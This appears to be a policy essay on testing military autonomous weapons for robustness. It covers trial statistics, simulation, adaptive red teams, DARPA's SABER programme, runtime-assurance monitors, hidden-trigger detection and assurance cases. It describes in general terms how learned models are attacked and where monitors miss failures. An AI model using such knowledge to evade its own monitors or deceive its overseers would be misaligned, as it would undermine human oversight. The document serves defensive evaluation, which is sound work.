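After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A weapon that failed more often than that would have had about a 95% chance or higher of failing at least once in those trials.

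Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, far more than any force could run with live munitions. The trials also have to be independent. If testers make ten nearly identical runs on each of 30 days, they may have only 30 independent trials, enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Now suppose that the munition fails 90% of the time in one condition that occurs once in a thousand trials, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so its chance of passing 300 random trials is

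(1 − 0.0009)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

The weapon passes about 76% of the time, and the 1% bound is correct, since the true failure rate is 0.09%. But an opponent who can create that condition defeats the weapon nine times in ten. The bound holds only while conditions occur as often as they did in the trials, and an opponent can change that.

Running more random trials is an inefficient remedy because testers would need about 3,300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they knew which condition to test, two trials would give them a 99% chance.

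DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, favours design of experiments, in which testers deliberately vary several conditions at once. This lets them cover many combinations of light, distance and weather with few trials, but they can only vary the conditions they have thought of.

### Simulation and range trials

A computer can run a weapon's software through thousands of simulated engagements overnight, including some too dangerous or too secret to stage outdoors, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator predicts no failures in a certain condition, and 20 live trials in that condition produce none, the live trials alone are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A million more simulated runs wouldn't lower that figure, because they would all share any mistake in the simulator.

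In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment as both an essential achievement and a cautionary example. The simulator eventually let testers study fights that they could not stage safely or affordably on a range. But its builders had great difficulty making it match real data closely enough for officials to rely on it when judging combat readiness. Simulating attacks that deceive a learned model may be even harder, because small details of texture and lighting can change the model's output.

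Simulation studies often don't check numerically whether their results match real-world data. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, compare their simulated stop-sign tests with data from a real test car, but describe the comparison as qualitative. Such a comparison can show that fog makes a detector worse in both settings, but not that the failure rates agree.

Range trials use real sensors, weather and crews, so they can expose faults that a simulator leaves out. But they only imitate the enemy. A range may have too few jammers, or its dummy vehicles may lack the coatings and camouflage an enemy would use. Testers may also avoid using their most sensitive methods outdoors, where a foreign satellite could observe them.

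### Red teams that can adapt

Red teams search directly for the one-in-a-thousand condition. To imitate an adaptive adversary, a team must be free to change its method after seeing how the weapon responds. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks made many published defences look stronger than they were, and a red team that works through such a list repeats that mistake.

When a red team finds no weakness, this shows only that these people, with this access and this much time, did not find one. The team's report should therefore state how its success rate changed with effort. If its best attack works 5% of the time after one week, 30% after four and 60% after twelve, and testing then stops, reviewers should expect an enemy with another twelve weeks to do better. If the rate instead stays at 5% through the twelfth week, there is much stronger evidence that the weapon can resist attack.

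The team also has to be independent, because even if nobody lies, a contractor that chooses the team, limits its methods and edits its report can get a reassuring result.

### Proofs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software obeys a written rule, such as never authorising an attack when the estimated position is outside a permitted area. The proof covers rare conditions as surely as common ones, which no number of trials can do.

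To extend the guarantee to the weapon's real position, engineers have to assume that the navigation error never exceeds some distance, such as 50 metres, and keep the weapon at least that far inside the boundary. Spoofing can cause a larger error. The proof is still useful because it lets a red team concentrate on the navigation system rather than on the code that enforces the boundary.

Recognition is much harder to verify. Before a computer could check that a weapon obeys the rule "never attack a bus", someone would have to define a bus in terms of pixels. The certificates available for learned models also do not show that a label is correct.

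A more practical use of proof is runtime assurance, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A simple monitor checks the complex software during operation and overrides it if the software exceeds a set limit. Engineers can verify the monitor even if they cannot verify the learned model. Like the safety trips on the X-62A, such a monitor misses any failure that stays within those limits.

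### Monitoring and retesting

A force can learn things in combat that it couldn't learn on a test range, because the opponent is real. Suppose a munition normally misses 30% of the time, and the force reviews its attacks in batches of 20, retesting whenever a batch contains 11 or more misses. At the normal miss rate, chance would trigger a retest in about 1.7% of batches. If an enemy countermeasure raised the miss rate to 70%, the first full batch affected would trigger a retest about 95% of the time.

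The same method is nearly useless for detecting rare attacks on the wrong target. If one attack in 1,000 hits a bystander, a batch of 20 has a 2% chance of including such an attack, and the force would still have to investigate to learn what the munition hit. Records are also incomplete because the munition usually destroys itself, and jamming may cut off its video in the engagements that investigators most need to see.

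After an update, 300 clean trials of the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. Repeating them live after every weekly update would take 15,600 trials a year. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea in 2024, and that updates are known to introduce bugs. They recommend automated regression testing, which reruns earlier tests after every change.

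A force could store every attack that has worked and replay it against each new model. If the model passes, those attacks no longer work as recorded. But an opponent would adapt them, as the Go researchers did against each retrained program, so the force also needs a new red-team campaign from time to time, though not after every update.

### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, as a programme to build a red team for military AI that would serve as an example for others. It is the most ambitious public attempt to get the missing evidence about fielded or nearly fielded systems. Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER also covers the surroundings,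 sensors, data and communications that the model depends on.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a 24-month schedule. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on an autonomous ground vehicle and nine on a drone. The last two months are for writing up. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, and the first sets a baseline.

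DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes experiments that each last at least seven days. The red team gets several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, which should show how much protection secrecy provides. DARPA sets no limit on computing but measures how much the team uses. It will also measure how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions, which tests of a model alone leave out. Improving the defences is outside the programme, though the defenders will get feedback.

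The main score is the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*_P *P* + *θ*_T *T* + *θ*_C *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. A team scores higher by doing more damage, working faster or spending less. The programme aims to raise *R* above the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the second, third and fourth experiments.

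*R* measures how much the red team improves, not how well the system resists. Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline is *P* = 0.8, *T* = 1 and *C* = 1, so the weighted sum is 0.933. If the team cuts its time and cost to 0.6 each, the sum falls to 0.667 and *R* rises by 40%, although the vehicle performs no worse than before. A reader would need *P*, *T* and *C* separately to judge the vehicle.

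The presentation also appears to contain two errors. It describes 1/*R* as a proxy for security risk, but 1/*R* falls as the red team gets better, when the risk should rise. It also lists the drone's mission failure rate as its performance under attack. With that value in the formula, a more successful attack would lower the red team's score, so DARPA presumably means the mission success rate under attack.

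The larger limitation is that the exercises mainly measure the ground vehicle's average speed and whether the drone's reconnaissance or strike mission fails. Neither measure distinguishes a drone that finds nothing from one that attacks the wrong object, so SABER could meet its goals and still provide little evidence about unintended engagements.

No results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware announced its own $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise would finish around February 2027 and the programme a year later, so the lack of results so far doesn't suggest failure.

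### What testers lack

Bastian's 2025 presentation lists four gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test its own AI by attacking it. The Pentagon had no test ground where red teams could combine physical, cyber and AI methods, no adequate tools, no established procedures, and no guidelines for accrediting the teams. But it already had a sequence of phases for testing against ordinary hackers, from early planning to a full mock attack. It has continued that work with a new manual on cyber testing during development, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026).

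Written guidance on AI has since improved. The September 2025 guidebook covers adversarial testing, continuous testing, and runtime assurance, and an earlier one covers AI-enabled systems in general. But the Pentagon's page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging. Testing also requires a test range and a trained team, which a guidebook can't provide.

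The most specific official list of shortages is in DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the office's March 2026 report. Three of its requests bear directly on autonomous weapons:

- Ranges need more transmitters, to reproduce the jamming and crowded radio signals of a modern war, and more imitation enemy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys.
- Testers need a credible synthetic range where they can run an autonomous system's real hardware and software against simulated conditions.
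- Cyber red teams need more people, and test teams need expertise in AI, software and data analysis.

The chapter adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. A simulation of a weapon facing an enemy's newest jammer may therefore rest on guesses about the jammer.

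Some of these shortages predate the recent cuts to DOT&E's staff. The National Academies warned in 2023 that the Air Force could not successfully bring AI into its systems without much better testing, and called earlier testing "notoriously under-resourced". In January 2025, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that DOT&E's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for emerging technologies such as AI. Test offices have an interest in asking for money, but the National Academies are outside the Defense Department and reached a similar view. DOT&E plans to study which skills it lost in the cuts, so it apparently doesn't yet know.

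### A regime with stated criteria

Published proposals already contain most parts of a better testing regime. The 2025 guidebook recommends certifying a system for particular tasks. Schmidt and colleagues want automated testing to keep pace with updates, under independent oversight. SABER varies the attackers' access and records their costs. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, calls for rigorous methods to check that systems meet technical standards and military policy.

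Combining these ideas, a force could write down the following before testing begins:

| Criterion | What the force states in advance | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which opponents it expects, what they know and what they can reach | It includes only attacks that the weapon already resists |
| Access | What software, hardware and data the testers receive | Testers get less than an enemy could learn from a captured weapon |
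| Budget | The testers' time, staff, money and computing | Testing stops while attacks are still improving |
| Independence | Who chooses, pays and can overrule the testers | The contractor controls the conditions or the report |
| Pass thresholds | The highest acceptable rate for each kind of failure | One average hides a severe weakness |
| Retesting | Which events reopen the approval | Only a fixed date does so |

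The thresholds should depend on the consequences. Vassilev and colleagues do this for cars by requiring the software to recognise a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. At 30 miles (48 kilometres) per hour, with a one-second reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A similar test for a munition would check whether it recognises a bus while it can still break off the attack. If it flies at 50 metres per second and needs two seconds to turn away, recognising the bus at 80 metres is too late.

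A force also needs different thresholds for missing a target and hitting the wrong one. Nine trials without a miss are enough to show that the miss rate is below 30%, but showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 hits the wrong object takes about 3,000 trials without such an error, most of which would have to be simulated. Each threshold should apply to the worst condition the red team finds within the threat model, because an opponent will choose that condition. If the thresholds applied to the average across conditions, a munition with a one-in-a-thousand weakness would pass easily.

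Weapons should be retested on a schedule and also after any event that changes the evidence about their resistance, such as a new sensor, a retrained model, a run of unexplained misses, the loss of an intact munition or a new discovery by outside researchers. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) described a previously overlooked weakness in the way some machines judge distance from camera images. Weapon tests done that summer might not have covered it. The finding doesn't show that any weapon is vulnerable, but a force whose weapons judge distance in a similar way would have good reason to check them.

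This testing regime would be slow and expensive for a cheap drone that a force expects to replace within weeks. Such a drone could have a smaller red-team budget if strict limits on its operating time and area kept it away from civilians. A smaller budget would be harder to justify for a drone that searches a town, even if the drone were cheap.

### The assurance case and its weakest step

No single test can establish that a weapon is resistant, so the evidence has to be combined. An assurance case does this in a structured argument, which British military projects usually have to present. A report by the National Academies cites the view that testing "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, Bieber and colleagues found that earlier Pentagon studies had only partly addressed how to certify autonomous systems.

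Suppose the overall claim is that, on certain roads during the next six months, fewer than one attack in 1,000 will hit anything other than a valid target, even if the enemy interferes. It could rest on five supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon rarely errs when nobody interferes | Range trials, and simulation checked against them | The trials left out local conditions |
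| It will not attack outside the permitted area | A proof of the area rule, and trials of the navigation system | An enemy causes a larger position error than the proof assumes |
| Known attacks do not push errors above the limit | Red-team trials, replayed after each update | The enemy adapts a known attack to the new model |
| The testers would have found any worse attack that the enemy could find | The testers' access, budget and record | The enemy is more able, more patient or luckier |
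| The force will notice a new attack in time | Engagement records and retesting triggers | The records are lost or nobody investigates |

The claim about the testers is the weakest because nobody can observe an enemy's ability directly. Test teams usually get far less time with a weapon than an enemy has to study it. Giving the testers full access is meant to compensate, but secrecy made little difference in RAND's small digital test, so access may help them less than it seems.

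One way to measure testers is to plant weaknesses and count how many they find, as the TrojAI programme did with hidden triggers. A team that finds 18 out of 20 is competent at finding weaknesses of that kind, but an enemy may find a kind that nobody thought to plant.

Another way is to use two teams that do not communicate. Suppose that one finds 10 weaknesses and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 discoveries are also 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is

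10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The teams have found 14 different weaknesses between them, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If some are hard for any team to find, both teams will tend to find the same easy ones, and the true number will be higher than estimated.

Any fixed standard for testers will also become outdated quickly. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is an artificial network on which people or programs practise attacks. This hacking test does not show that the models can deceive a weapon's sensors. But a red team accredited before such models existed may no longer match an enemy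 who uses them, unless it uses them too.

An invented calculation shows why this step deserves so much attention. Suppose reviewers think there is a 70% chance that the testers were as able as the enemy. If they were, the clean result makes the reviewers 95% sure that the weapon is resistant. If they weren't, the reviewers are only 40% sure. Their overall confidence is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

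Running enough extra trials to raise the 95% to 99% would increase overall confidence to only 81%. Using better testers to raise the 70% to 90% would increase it to nearly 90%. At this point, it is more useful to spend money on a stronger red team than on repeating its tests.

A force can also make the more modest claim that a skilled team with full access, six months and a certain budget failed to push errors above the limit, rather than claim that the testers matched the enemy. Reviewers can check the modest claim, but they would then need an intelligence judgement about whether the enemy will invest more. Such judgements can be badly wrong, as the unencrypted Predator video showed. But reviewers would at least know which judgement the argument depends on, and new intelligence about the enemy's efforts would be a reason to reopen it.

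### What a force could disclose

DARPA requires a SECRET clearance for SABER's field experiments and must approve any publication in advance. These rules are reasonable because a detailed account of a successful attack could help an enemy repeat it, but they also exclude many of the outside researchers who might notice a bad test. Outsiders exposed the errors behind many published defences, and far fewer of them can check a classified evaluation. A second cleared team, with no stake in the first team's conclusions, could replace some of that scrutiny.

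A military could disclose the most to legislators, because the defence committees in Congress already handle classified material. It could show them each weapon's thresholds, worst results, waivers and unrepaired weaknesses. Few members have the expertise to judge an attack on a neural network, but they could still ask whether the testers ran out of time, or whether officials relaxed a threshold after the weapon failed to meet it.

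Allies mainly need to know how to stay safe. A force could tell them where a weapon will operate, which software version it uses and which precautions their aircraft and vehicles should take, without explaining how to cause a mistake. But if allies must keep one type of vehicle out of an area, an enemy who learns of the rule may guess that the weapon misidentifies that type. Applying the same precaution to several types would make the weakness harder to guess.

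A force could publish how many weapons it tested, how long the red teams worked, what access they had, who employed the teams and how many weapons met thresholds set in advance. The Pentagon's DOT&E has published totals for survivable systems without naming the systems that failed. Totals could more easily reveal which weapon failed when a category contains only one or two, so the force might have to combine categories or fix the weaknesses before publishing.

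Outsiders would still have to trust that officials had not changed the thresholds after seeing the results. A force could reduce the need for that trust by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its test plan before the trials. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the document. It reveals practically nothing about a long, detailed plan but changes if anybody alters a word. A cleared inspector could later check it against the plan the testers used to see whether officials had changed the thresholds, but would still have to judge whether the thresholds were strict enough.
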